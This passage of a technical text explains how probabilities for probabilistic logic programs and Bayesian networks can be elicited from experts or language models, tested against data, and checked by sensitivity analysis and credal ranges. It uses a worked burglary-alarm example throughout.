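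An estimate of 0.2 is twenty times too high, but its error is almost three quarters smaller than the uniform guess's. The table also shows that the answer to a query can change a lot even when the divergence is tiny.

Weighting rows can also hide errors. In the alarm network, an earthquake without a burglary has probability 0.0198, so its row gets very little weight. Changing that row's entry from 0.3 to 0.5 adds only about 0.002 to the network's divergence, but lowers the probability of a burglary given the alarm to 0.476. When Nafar and colleagues weighted every row equally, estimating one entry at a time still worked best, but the whole-row answers were worse than the uniform guess for most models.

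According to the collection's labels, only some networks have "true" probabilities estimated from data. The others have probabilities that came from experts, established knowledge, a mixture of sources, or someone who made them up for a demonstration. Nafar and colleagues break down their results by subject and table size, but not by where the numbers came from. If a table came from experts, a low divergence means that the model's probabilities are close to the experts', which may be wrong. In the oesophagus project, about a third of the specialists' numbers that the team could check fell outside the range that patient records supported.

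The models' training text may even have included the answers. The networks are public, and Nafar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

### Adding a model's estimates to a few records

Someone with a few records can use a language model's estimate as the prior in the pseudocount formula and update it with the records. Nafar and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o's estimates and artificial records drawn from the eighty networks. Combining the estimates with only three records gave a lower divergence than counting alone did with thirty. Counting alone became the best method only at 10,000 records.

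They gave the prior a weight of 1/N for N records. With ten records, the prior counts as a tenth of an observation, so the model's estimate contributes at most 9 per cent of the result in any row with a matching record. The estimates therefore matter mainly in rows with no matching records. This weight would suit the alarm program badly. If a model estimated the burglary rate at 0.01 and the owner then recorded three quiet nights, the estimate would fall to 0.001, and the probability of a burglary given the alarm would fall to 0.131.

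Nafar and colleagues also tested whether better tables lead to better decisions. They used networks to classify cases in nine real data sets, where a network might, for example, predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The score, called F1, combines how many of the cases assigned to a class belong there with how many of that class's cases the network finds. A perfect score is 1. With graphs learned from the data, the average scores were:

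| source of the probabilities | 10 records | 20 records | all training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| data alone | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| data with GPT-4o's estimates as priors | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

GPT-4o's estimates without any data scored 0.57, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. The gain with few records is useful, but three of the nine data sets account for most of it. On another data set, the priors lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.91. The method also used more data than the first column shows, because Nafar and colleagues learned the graphs from all the training records and chose the weight of the prior using records outside the ten.

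The averages don't show how unreliable a single model can be. On a data set of votes in the US Congress, tables from DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 0.93, those from GPT-4o scored 0.24, and those from GPT-4o's smaller version scored 0.05. The task is to choose between two parties, so a classifier that scores 0.05 is wrong almost every time, and reversing its answers would have worked far better.

Memory is again a problem with the *Titanic* data. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) showed three language models one row from each of eleven data sets, without column headings, and asked which data set each row came from. All three models recognised the *Titanic* row.

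Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) avoided this difficulty in *AutoElicit* by including data that no language model could have seen. They were building a statistical model to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia, using sensors in their homes. The model multiplies each measurement, such as the number of bathroom visits, by a weight, and they asked language models what each weight was likely to be. They worded the question 100 ways to reduce the effect of wording. Each answer gave a best guess and a standard deviation, and they used a mixture of all 100 as the prior.

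The private data covered 78 people and 371 days on which a urine test had shown whether there was an infection. Priors from all three language models improved accuracy at every amount of training data. With these priors, the infection model needed only about 15 labelled days to match its best accuracy without them, which would have saved 220 days of collecting labels. This is better evidence than a good score on a famous data set, but the priors were for the weights of a statistical model, not for probabilities that a programmer could type into ProbLog.

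### Tests against measured frequencies

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, checked newer models against surveys and other measured data. They asked 400 questions, such as what share of a country's men had high blood pressure or what share of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The answers had to be calculated from the raw data and were not published in that form, so a model could not simply repeat them.

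The better models were fairly accurate, with a median error of about 23 per cent of the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 16 and 21 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median error of around 90 per cent. An error of 23 per cent would put trips_e at 0.23 or 0.37, and the probability of a burglary given the alarm at 0.66 or 0.55 respectively. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve the estimates, which fits what Nafar and colleagues found with older models. In a small follow-up experiment, letting the models search the web made the estimates worse overall.

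The models were much worse at judging their own accuracy. Hobor and colleagues asked them to give, with each estimate, a range that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. The ranges contained it only 9 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Cooke's method would give an expert with this record almost no weight.

The models also tended to guess too low on questions from a US health survey, where their median estimate was 18.0 per cent and the true median was 40.3 per cent. They beat a constant guess of 50 per cent on 97.5 per cent of the questions about rare conditions, but on only 57.8 per cent of those about common ones. A model that tends to give low estimates will look accurate wherever the true values are low.

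Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges with conformal prediction. They set aside some questions with known answers, divided the model's error on each by the width of its range, and found the value that 95 per cent of these ratios did not exceed. Suppose that value is 2 and the model estimates trips_e at 0.3, with a range from 0.25 to 0.35. The width is 0.1, so the corrected range is 0.3 ± 0.2, or from 0.1 to 0.5. Afterwards, most of the ranges contained the true value about as often as they should. But the method guarantees this only if new questions resemble those set aside, and a model's record on blood pressure may be a poor guide to its estimates for alarms.

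Selby and colleagues had earlier checked models' priors against weather records. They asked several models to describe the usual December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities, then calculated how many days of real weather data a simple statistical method would need to make better predictions. In many cases it needed only two, the minimum needed to calculate a standard deviation, so those priors were almost useless.

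They also compared models with six psychologists who had estimated typical results in their own fields. The models' estimates of correlations had little in common with the psychologists', and telling a model to play an expert in a particular field made no noticeable difference. The models differed greatly in how much weight they gave their own priors. One model sometimes gave pseudocounts of 1,000 or more, so an owner who accepted such a prior for burglary would need years of records to correct it.

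Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the exact error rates are out of date. Larger models generally did better, and current ones may be more accurate. But the problems with the standard used to judge accuracy remain, because they don't depend on the model tested.

### Ratings, comparisons and rules

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, ask a language model for less exact information. The model first lists factors that could affect an outcome. It then rates how likely the outcome is for various combinations of those factors, on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The software converts the ratings into numbers (0, 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100 per cent) and adjusts a probability pⱼ for each factor until this formula comes as close as possible to all of them:

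P(outcome) = ∏ pⱼ / (∏ pⱼ + ∏ (1 − pⱼ)) (over all the factors j)

If two factors each make the outcome 75 per cent likely on their own, the formula gives 0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.9 for both together. Fitting many ratings at once reduces the effect of any single bad one.

The formula assumes a base rate of 0.5, so it has the same problem as uniform priors. In Pollock's example of a rare disease, it would give the disease a lower probability after two positive tests than after one.

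Feng and colleagues tested the system on 350 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair favoured the same outcome, and people had judged which favoured it more strongly or whether they were equal. The system had an F1 score of 0.59, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4 when it stated a probability for each situation separately, and 0.33 for random guessing. GPT-4 scored 0.54 when it only had to compare the two situations. The cancer specialists in the oesophagus project had also found some comparisons easier than giving separate numbers. Token probabilities again did worse than stated ones in both of the models that Feng and colleagues tested this way. All these scores measure agreement with people's judgements, and nobody checked how often the outcomes occurred.

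Language models can also propose the graph or the rules. In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025) used one model to suggest causes and effects in a data set about sleep and a second to check them. They count the resulting network's lower entropy as an advantage over its rivals. Low entropy shows only that a network gives confident answers. A table of zeros and ones has an entropy of 0 even if every entry is wrong. *ANCHOR* (2026), which extends BIRD's approach, warns that a language model's biases and invented structures may pass into the Bayesian model built from its answers.

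A wrong graph can also change a model's estimates. In *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4, how strongly each variable in seven published networks affects the next. In one network, false arrows generally made the estimates worse, but one of them halved GPT-5.4's error, which suggests that its estimates depend partly on how the question is laid out. The larger models also gave different answers when asked the same question 25 times, even at the setting that should remove randomness. Yamaoka and colleagues advise against using such estimates in real medical decisions.

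None of these studies had a model write a whole ProbLog program, including its probabilities. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) comes closest to logic programming, but it uses the language model only to resolve ambiguities in a text. A grammar then turns the text into logical statements, and a separate program does the reasoning. The results for Bayesian networks should carry over to some extent, because a ProbLog program can represent the same probability tables. But a model that wrote the whole program would also have to choose the rules. It could leave out a cause, such as a flat battery, and the omission would be hard to notice because the program would have no blank where a probability should be.

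### A new source or a summary

A language model's estimate of a burglary rate comes from what people have written about burglaries, including surveys, news reports and guesses. Such estimates can still help with premise 2 of the objection, that the necessary information is usually missing. Sometimes the information exists but is scattered over thousands of documents that the programmer has no time to read. A model can also apply general knowledge to a case nobody has written about, as the infection study shows. But if nobody has recorded what earthquakes do to alarms like this one, the model's estimate is only an educated guess based on similar devices.

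A model's agreement with an expert may not be additional evidence. Suppose a criminologist puts the burglary rate at 0.01 with a weight of 200 nights, and a model gives the same rate and weight. If both rely on one published survey, the owner should still use a weight of 200. After 300 nights without a burglary, the estimated rate would be 0.004, and the probability of a burglary given the alarm would be 0.376. Adding the two weights would count the survey twice, giving a rate of 0.0057 and a probability of 0.463. Asking several models does not solve this, since they have learned from much of the same text.

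Some of the checks for human experts also work for models. The owner can ask a model about failure rates that a manufacturer has measured but not published, and compare its answers with the measurements. The questions should cover the same subject as the missing number and state the period, because a yearly burglary rate is the wrong number for a program that covers one night. It also helps to word each question in several ways and to ask about the opposite event. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 that an earthquake trips the alarm and 0.5 that the alarm stays silent. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.375 and 0.625, which add up to 1, but the programmer should still treat the original mismatch as a warning about both numbers, just as an elicitor would have asked a technician to reconsider.

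## Finding out which numbers matter

The owner might now have two estimates for trips_e, 0.3 from a technician and 0.2 from a language model. When the alarm rings, the first gives a burglary probability of 0.603 and the second gives 0.695. An owner who calls the police whenever a burglary is more likely than not would call in both cases, so it would not matter which estimate is better. Premise 3 of the objection, that the answer depends on the numbers, can therefore fail for a particular input even when nobody knows that input's true value, and sensitivity analysis is a way to check whether it does.

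### How the answer follows one input

Suppose a probabilistic fact has probability x. Every possible world in which it is true contains the factor x, and every other world contains the factor 1 − x. The probability of any query q is therefore:

P(q) = x × P(q if the fact is true) + (1 − x) × P(q if the fact is false)

This is linear in x. For example, if x is the base rate for burglary, P(alarm) = 0.9006x + 0.006(1 − x) = 0.006 + 0.8946x.

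A posterior is one such probability divided by another. van der Gaag and Renooij (2001), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, call the result a sensitivity function and write it as (ax + b) / (cx + d), where the four constants depend on the other inputs. For the burglary it is:

P(burglary given alarm) = 0.9006x / (0.006 + 0.8946x)

A programmer can find these constants without special software by running the program with burglary set to 0 and then to 1. This gives two points on each straight line, which is enough to draw both.

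With x = 0.01 the function gives the familiar 0.603, and with x = 0.001 it gives 0.131. A burglary remains more likely than not as long as x is above 0.0066. The same calculation for each of the four inputs, with the others fixed, gives:

| input | value | slope of the answer | burglary is more likely than not while the input is |
|---|---|---|---|
| burglary | 0.01 | 24.2 | above 0.0066 |
| earthquake | 0.02 | −12.0 | below 0.030 |
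| trips_b | 0.9 | 0.26 | above 0.59 |
| trips_e | 0.3 | −0.80 | below 0.455 |

The slope is how much the answer changes per unit change in the input. Raising the base rate for burglary by 0.001 adds about 0.024 to the answer, while lowering trips_b from 0.9 to 0.8 only reduces it to 0.574. So the manufacturer's tests of the alarm are much less useful to this owner than good crime statistics.

A slope is reliable only for small changes. Extending the straight line from 0.01 down to 0.001 would predict an answer of 0.385, far above the correct 0.131. In a cancer network, van der Gaag and Renooij found that the slope for one input was 0.53 at its value of 0.07 but would have been 4.74 at 0.02. For decisions, they prefer to measure how far an input can move before a different outcome becomes the most probable, which they call the admissible deviation. For trips_b, it is 0.31 downwards and unlimited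 upwards.

The results also depend on the evidence. If the alarm is silent, lowering trips_b from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the probability of a burglary, from 0.0010 to 0.0020. This change is too small to affect an owner's decision about whether to call the police, but it matters to an insurer adding up undetected burglaries across a whole city.

### A limit on how far the answer can move

Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, proved a bound that applies without any knowledge of the rest of the model. If O is the odds of something before a change to one input, and O′ is its odds afterwards, then:

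|ln O′(query) − ln O(query)| ≤ |ln O′(input) − ln O(input)|

When an input probability changes, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of a query never change by more than the log-odds of that input. This theorem covers two-valued variables in a Bayesian network, and a probabilistic fact is such a variable.

When the base rate for burglary falls from 0.01 to 0.001, its odds fall from 0.0101 to 0.0010, a factor of 10.09. The odds of a burglary given the alarm fall from 1.516 to 0.150, also a factor of 10.09. Both log-odds fall by 2.31, so the bound holds with equality. This always happens when the input is the prior of the query, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by a ratio that does not depend on the prior.

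For other inputs the bound can be much too cautious. Lowering trips_b from 0.9 to 0.8 changes its odds from 9 to 4. The bound then guarantees that the answer will stay between 0.40 and 0.77, but the answer moves by only 0.03.

The bound helps to explain which numbers need care. Suppose a query has probability 0.9 and the user wants it to stay between 0.85 and 0.95. An input of 0.5 can then move between 0.39 and 0.61 without taking the query out of that range, but an input of 0.01 is sure to be safe only between 0.0063 and 0.0158. Small absolute errors in inputs near 0 or 1 can change the answer a lot, especially when the answer is near 0.5.

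Chan and Darwiche give an extreme example with two independent facts. In one version, the first has probability 0.001 and the second 0.999, and the evidence is that both are true or both are false. These two cases are equally likely, so the second fact has probability 0.5 given the evidence. If the programmer changes the first fact's probability from 0.001 to 0, that 0.5 falls to 0.

When one number in a logic program applies to many facts, the bound no longer holds for that number. The program for a street of a hundred houses uses a single 0.01 as each house's probability of burglary. The probability that at least one house has a burglary is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634, and changing the 0.01 to 0.02 raises it to 0.867. This change raises the log-odds of the input by 0.70 but those of the query by 1.33. The theorem applies to each of the hundred facts separately, so their effects on the query can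 add up.

### Adding noise to every number

Other researchers have tested whole networks by changing all the numbers at once. Ng and Abramson (1991), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, tested a network that diagnoses 63 diseases of the lymph system. It correctly diagnosed 98.3 per cent of 60 textbook cases. When they replaced the experts' base rates with the same rate for every disease, this fell to 88.3 per cent, a loss of six cases.

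In their first study, Ng and Abramson added random noise directly to the conditional probabilities. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.005 reduced accuracy to 90.0 per cent, and 0.05 reduced it to 70.7 per cent. They later decided it was a mistake to disturb probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which expressed certainty. In a second study they left these alone and added the noise to the log-odds of the others, which changes probabilities close to 0 or 1 only slightly. With a standard deviation of 0.25, accuracy was still 90.3 per cent.

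The two kinds of noise are on different scales, so their standard deviations can't be compared directly. A step of 0.25 in log-odds moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.56, so the fair comparison is with noise of about 0.05 in the first study. The difference is still large, 90.3 against 70.7 per cent, which suggests that most of the harm came from the extreme probabilities.

The best-known evidence that rough numbers are good enough comes from two 1996 papers by the same group, *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues) and the shorter *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues). The group took three networks for liver and bile diseases from the large medical network CPCS-BN. The three networks had two, three and four diseases and between 42 and 245 variables.

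They also added noise to the log-odds, but used base-10 logarithms and much larger standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3. One standard deviation of the weakest noise multiplies or divides the odds by ten, which turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. They added noise to the base rates, rule strengths and leaks separately, and made ten noisy versions of each network for each setting. In all, they ran the networks 291,200 times on artificial patients generated from the full CPCS network.

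Pradhan and colleagues measured performance as the average probability that a network assigned to each disease's true status, present or absent. With complete evidence and no noise, it was 0.978. Even strong noise lowered it surprisingly little. Errors in rule strengths did the most harm. Errors in base rates and leaks had smaller effects until the standard deviation reached 3, when performance fell sharply. They also found no significant loss when they reduced the four levels of each disease and symptom (absent, mild, moderate and severe) to absent and present.

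Henrion and colleagues offer two main explanations. One is that many of the correct answers were close to 0 or 1, where noise has little effect, as Chan and Darwiche's bound later confirmed. A patient with twenty clear symptoms of a disease probably has it, even if the estimates of how strongly each symptom indicates the disease are somewhat wrong.

The other explanation is that random errors cancel out in an average. Suppose a disease has probability 0.7 given certain symptoms. An accurate system always answers 0.7, while a noisy one answers 1 half of the time and 0.4 the other half. The noisy answers also average 0.7, so both systems give the truth an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. (The paper prints 0.56.)

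### Why rough numbers may still fail

That second explanation also shows a weakness in the measure. A patient for whom the system outputs 0.4 may be treated differently from one for whom it outputs 1, and a correct average helps neither of them. A system that always output 1 would even score 0.70, better than the accurate system. The squared-error score used for weather forecasters, where lower is better, reveals the problem by giving the accurate system 0.21 and the noisy one 0.30. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can reward wrong probabilities.

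Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, made a similar criticism and proposed looking at the order of the most probable causes instead. They also objected to very strong log-odds noise, because it pushes most probabilities towards 0 or 1 and no longer resembles uncertainty about the original value. They tested three networks for diagnosing faults in aircraft systems and found that some were more sensitive than earlier work had suggested.

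Onisko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the 1996 experiment on Hepar II, a network of 70 variables for liver diseases whose probabilities come from patient records. The average probability the network assigned to the true disease rose as they added noise. They think this is probably because noise tends to increase small base rates. Multiplying the odds of a 0.01 probability by ten gives 0.092, and dividing them by ten gives 0.001, for an average of 0.046. When they counted correct diagnoses instead, noise made the network less accurate, though small amounts had very little effect.

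In an earlier paper, *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, Onisko and Druzdzel put the limit of this safe region at a standard deviation of roughly 0.2. Noise of that size in the base rate for burglary would change the owner's answer to 0.49 or 0.71. A network's success rate over hundreds of patients can stay nearly the same even when its answers for borderline cases shift enough to change the decision.

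The oesophagus network contained 932 input probabilities when van der Gaag and Renooij analysed it. For one patient, the most probable stage of the cancer was IIA. Lowering a single input from 0.05 to 0.048 changed it to stage III, which could lead to a different treatment. That input was the probability that a CT scan shows the tumour invading the space between the lungs when it has not spread to any neighbouring organ. For another patient, a similar input for false signs of cancer in the lungs could take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the most probable stage.

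Noise experiments also usually assume that errors are random, whereas experts tend to err in one direction. Onisko and Druzdzel therefore tested biased noise and found that overconfidence did less harm than random noise, and underconfidence did more. This is partly due to how they defined the two. Their overconfident noise lowers the smallest probability in a row and raises the largest, so it never changes which outcome is most probable. Their underconfident noise can change this. With a standard deviation of 1, a typical step turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.47 and 0.53. The result is therefore not a good reason to encourage experts to exaggerate.

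Henrion and colleagues studied diagnosis and expected predictions to be more sensitive. They also noted that networks without noisy-or might behave differently. *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks* (van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues, 2013) adds that the three networks had a relatively simple structure.

### Rounding

If exact values are unimportant, a programmer should be able to round them. In an early test of this on MYCIN, a system for diagnosing infections, Clancey and Cooper replaced the 1,000-step scale for certainty factors with coarser and coarser ones. This had no noticeable effect until only three steps remained.

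Onisko and Druzdzel did the same with Hepar II's 2,139 probabilities. They rounded them in two ways, once allowing zeros and once replacing every new zero with a very small number such as 0.001. The table gives the share of patients whose disease the network identified correctly:

| rounded to multiples of | zeros allowed | zeros replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| 0.1 | 0.295 | 0.582 |
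| 0.2 | 0.219 | 0.575 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.161 | 0.479 |

Rounding to tenths halved the accuracy when rare events could be rounded to zero, and so treated as impossible, but hardly affected it otherwise. Even in the last row, where every input is either almost 0 or almost 1, the network identified 48 per cent of the diseases.

The alarm program behaves the same way. Rounded to tenths, the probabilities of burglary and earthquake both become 0, so the program gives the alarm no chance of ringing. The probability of a burglary given that the alarm rings is then 0 divided by 0. If the programmer replaces both zeros with 0.001, the answer is 0.750, and with 0.01 it is 0.752. The choice of small number barely matters here because the answer depends mainly on how common burglaries are compared with earthquakes, and both zeros get the same replacement.

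Predictions are more sensitive to errors in the base rates. With both base rates set to 0.001, the program gives the alarm a probability of 0.0012 instead of 0.0149. An owner who only wants to explain a ringing alarm could accept such rough inputs, but a security company using them to decide how many guards to employ would expect less than a tenth of the real number of calls.

### Refining only what matters

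The elicitors in the oesophagus project accepted rough values at first. Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, describe how to find the ones that need refining:

1. Get a rough estimate for every input, together with a plausible range.
2. Vary each input over its range and record how far the answer moves.
3. Question the experts more carefully about the most influential inputs.
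4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network behaves well enough, further work would cost more than it is worth, or nobody knows any more.

Returning to step 2 is necessary because changing one input can alter the influence of the others. For the alarm program, the first round might look like this:

| input | estimate | plausible range | burglary, given the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| burglary | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.430 to 0.754 |
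| earthquake | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.752 to 0.503 |
| trips_b | 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.574 to 0.615 |
| trips_e | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.820 to 0.476 |

Only burglary and trips_e can take the answer below 0.5, so the owner should improve the estimates for these two. Suppose police records narrow the range for burglary to between 0.008 and 0.012, and a technician narrows trips_e to between 0.25 and 0.35. Varying burglary over its new range then moves the answer from 0.548 up to 0.646, and varying trips_e moves it from 0.645 down to 0.565. No single input can now change the decision, and the owner didn't have to improve the estimates for earthquake and trips_b.

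The table shows why a slope alone is a poor guide to where to spend effort. The answer's slope is fifteen times as steep for the earthquake rate as for trips_e, but trips_e changes the answer more because the owner is much less sure of its value. The ranges therefore matter as much as the model, and someone has to supply them. If an overconfident expert gives a narrow range for a bad estimate, that input will look less important than it is.

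How much work the method saves depends on the network and the evidence. In the oesophagus network, only 206 of the 932 inputs influenced the stage of the cancer before van der Gaag and Renooij entered information about a patient, but for some patients the number rose as high as 826. Anyone who analysed the network only without evidence would have dismissed many inputs that matter for those patients.

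### Working backwards from the answer

An expert may be more confident about what the answer should be than about the inputs. Chan and Darwiche's program SamIam therefore searches for changes to single inputs that would produce the answer the expert expects. In one example, a network gave a probability of 0.25 that there was a fire in a building, given smoke but no report of people leaving. Chan and Darwiche thought the probability should be at least 0.5. SamIam found five possible changes, but three were absurd, such as raising the probability that someone had tampered with the alarm from 0.02 to 0.80. The two sensible changes were to raise the base rate for fire from 0.01 to 0.03, or to lower the probability of smoke without a fire from 0.01 to 0.003.

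Suppose a police officer tells the owner that only 30 per cent of ringing alarms in the area are due to burglars. The same method gives three ways to bring the program's answer down from 0.603:

| input | old value | value needed | change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| burglary | 0.01 | 0.0028 | 1.26 |
| earthquake | 0.02 | 0.071 | 1.32 |
| trips_b | 0.9 | 0.25 | 3.30 |
| trips_e | 0.3 | impossible | – |

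Chan and Darwiche recommend the smallest change in log-odds because, by their theorem, it limits the effect on every other query. This rule is sensible for protecting the rest of the model, but it doesn't help determine whether the town has few burglaries or many earthquakes.

Chan and Darwiche extended the search to several inputs at once in a later paper, *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, again looking for the change that disturbs the model least. The known methods take exponentially more time as the network grows, and *The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning* concludes that we can't expect efficient methods that work in general.

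*Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks* (2021) replaces some of the numbers in a network with letters, then looks for values that meet a condition, such as a minimum probability for a query or the smallest change from the old values. It notes that ordinary one-way analysis covers only a letter that appears in one row of one table. That excludes the 0.01 for burglary in the street program, because it applies to a hundred houses.

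All these tools take Bayesian networks as input, so a programmer has to convert a logic program into a network before using them. Poole showed how to do this for programs without logical variables. A program with logical variables, such as the one for the street, first needs a separate copy of each rule for every house. Software that learns a program's inputs from gradients already computes the slopes of a query's probability with respect to those inputs, because the slopes make up the gradient. For a posterior, the programmer still has to combine the slopes of two probabilities, P(burglary and alarm) and P(alarm).

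### Several errors at once

After narrowing two of the ranges, the owner found that changing any single input within its range could not bring the probability of a burglary given the alarm below 0.5. But all four estimates could be somewhat wrong at once. If burglary is 0.008, earthquake 0.03, trips_b 0.8 and trips_e 0.35, all within their ranges, the probability is 0.381.

Errors can also cancel. Doubling the base rate for burglary gives 0.754, and doubling the one for earthquakes gives 0.431, but doubling both gives 0.605, almost the original answer. If the owner's estimates are both too low because they come from an unusually quiet year, the result may still be close to correct. But if burglary is twice as common and earthquakes half as common as the owner thinks, the correct answer is 0.860.

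One can vary two inputs together, but the number of pairs grows quickly and the results for three or more inputs are hard to picture. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision-Theoretic Networks* (Coupé, 2000) describes uncertainty analysis, which draws a random value for every input, computes the answer and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of answers. This distribution accounts for errors in several inputs at once, but van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues point out that it does not show which inputs caused the spread. The method also needs a distribution for each input, and the usual bell curve works badly for something like a burglary rate of 0.01 because many of the values it produces are below 0. The owner could also carry the ranges themselves through the calculation.

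### Errors in the rules

Every method so far varies the numbers and keeps the graph or rules fixed. Rohmer (2020), in the review *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks*, also assumes that the builder has already chosen the graph.

In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure*, Onisko and Druzdzel (2024) tested what happens when the graph is wrong. They removed variables and arrows from medical networks, then relearned the remaining probabilities from the data. Most networks tolerated a few errors. But in a network that classifies recordings of fetal heartbeats, removing the most informative fifth of the variables lowered a score for recognising normal recordings from 0.945 to 0.833. Removing two fifths lowered it to 0.637, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

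They advise builders to concentrate on the structure and worry less about the precision of the numbers. But the two kinds of error are hard to compare, because removing a variable also removes information about the patient, whereas adding noise to a probability does not.

Leaving a rule out of a probabilistic logic program implicitly sets its probability to 0, as with the leak in the alarm program. The slope of the answer with respect to the leak is about −40 at 0, steeper than for any of the four numbers written in the program. A sensitivity analysis of only those four numbers would have missed the leak.

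## Using ranges in place of exact numbers

A sensitivity analysis starts with an exact number for every input and measures how much an error would matter. If the owner knows only that burglars come between one night in 1,000 and one night in 50, they could instead enter that range and accept a range as the answer. Using a range contradicts premise 1 of the objection, that the program needs a number for every uncertain input.

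### Bounds from logic alone

The most cautious version assumes nothing except logic and the laws of probability. The mathematician George Boole worked on it in the nineteenth century, and *Probabilistic Logic* (Nilsson, 1986) proposed it for artificial intelligence. In Nilsson's logic, the truth value of a sentence is its probability, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose that A has probability 0.7 and B has probability 0.6, and nobody knows how they are connected. If t is the probability that both are true, the other three combinations follow:

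| A | B | probability |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | t |
| true | false | 0.7 − t |
| false | true | 0.6 − t |
| false | false | t − 0.3 |

None of these can be negative, so t lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Assuming independence would pick out 0.42. In general:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The bounds widen when one rule feeds into another. Take a chain of rules in which each conclusion needs the previous one and a further fact:

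```
b :- a, r1.
c :- b, r2.
d :- c, r3.
```

If a and every r have probability 0.9, the results are:

| statement | no assumption | independent facts |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.81 |
| c | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.729 |
| d | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.656 |
| conclusion of the ninth rule | 0 to 0.9 | 0.349 |

The ninth conclusion depends on ten facts, like the ten-step plan that would have counted as a probable success under McCarthy and Hayes's rules. If each fact fails one time in ten, the plan succeeds nine times in ten when all the facts fail on the same occasions, but never succeeds when each fails on a different tenth of the occasions.

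Logic alone constrains the alarm program's probabilities even less. Without the independence assumption, the alarm could ring with any probability from 0 to 0.03, and the probability of a burglary when it rings could be anything from 0 to 1. For example, burglars might come only on nights when the sensor isn't working. Most methods therefore keep that assumption and replace only the exact numbers with ranges.

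### Credal sets

Each burglary rate between 0.001 and 0.02 gives a different probability distribution over the sixteen possible worlds. Together these distributions form a credal set, which people use when they cannot justify choosing a single distribution. To answer a query, the software finds its lower and upper probabilities, which are the lowest and highest probabilities that any distribution in the set gives the query.

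If the burglary rate is x, the probability of a burglary given the alarm is 0.9006x / (0.006 + 0.8946x). This probability rises with x, so we only need to calculate it at the two ends of the range. A rate of 0.001 gives 0.131 and a rate of 0.02 gives 0.754, so the owner's answer is "between 0.13 and 0.75".

Interval arithmetic gives the wrong range for the probability of a burglary given an alarm, because it ignores that the numerator and denominator depend on the same unknown burglary rate. The probability of a burglary together with an alarm runs from 0.0009 to 0.0180, and the probability of an alarm from 0.0069 to 0.0239. Dividing the smallest numerator by the largest denominator gives 0.038, and dividing the largest numerator by the smallest denominator gives 2.61, which isn't a probability. The second division combines a numerator that assumes a burglary rate of 0.02 with a denominator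 that assumes 0.001.

Several inputs can have ranges at once. With the four ranges the owner had after consulting the police and a technician, the answer runs from 0.381, the result for the unfavourable combination calculated earlier, to 0.822.

### Programs with several models

A range can also come from the rules. Suppose the owner and a neighbour have agreed that one of them will call the police when the alarm rings, but not which one:

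```
owner_calls :- alarm, \+neighbour_calls.
neighbour_calls :- alarm, \+owner_calls.
```

When the alarm rings, these rules have two solutions, called stable models. In one the owner calls, and in the other the neighbour does. The ordinary distribution semantics assumes that each choice of facts leads to only one model, so it does not cover this program. Cozman and Mauá (2017), in *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs*, recommend what they call the credal semantics, which they take from earlier work by Thomas Lukasiewicz. It allows every way of dividing a choice's probability among its models:

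- The lower probability of a query is the total probability of the choices of facts for which the query is true in every model.
- The upper probability is the total for the choices where it is true in at least one model.

The owner therefore calls with a probability between 0 and 0.0149. If the programmer adds two rules saying that someone calls if either person does, the statement "someone calls" has a probability of exactly 0.0149, because it is true in both models. The well-founded semantics, a rival approach, leaves all three statements undefined whenever the alarm rings. Cozman and Mauá consider this failure to reason by cases a weakness.

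They defend the range as the best bound that follows from what the programmer wrote. One example is a program that colours a graph so that no two linked points share a colour. If several colourings are possible and the program doesn't specify which to prefer, they see no reason to insist on one distribution over them. However, if some choice of facts makes the rules contradict each other, there is no model to give that choice's probability to, and the whole program has no credal semantics.

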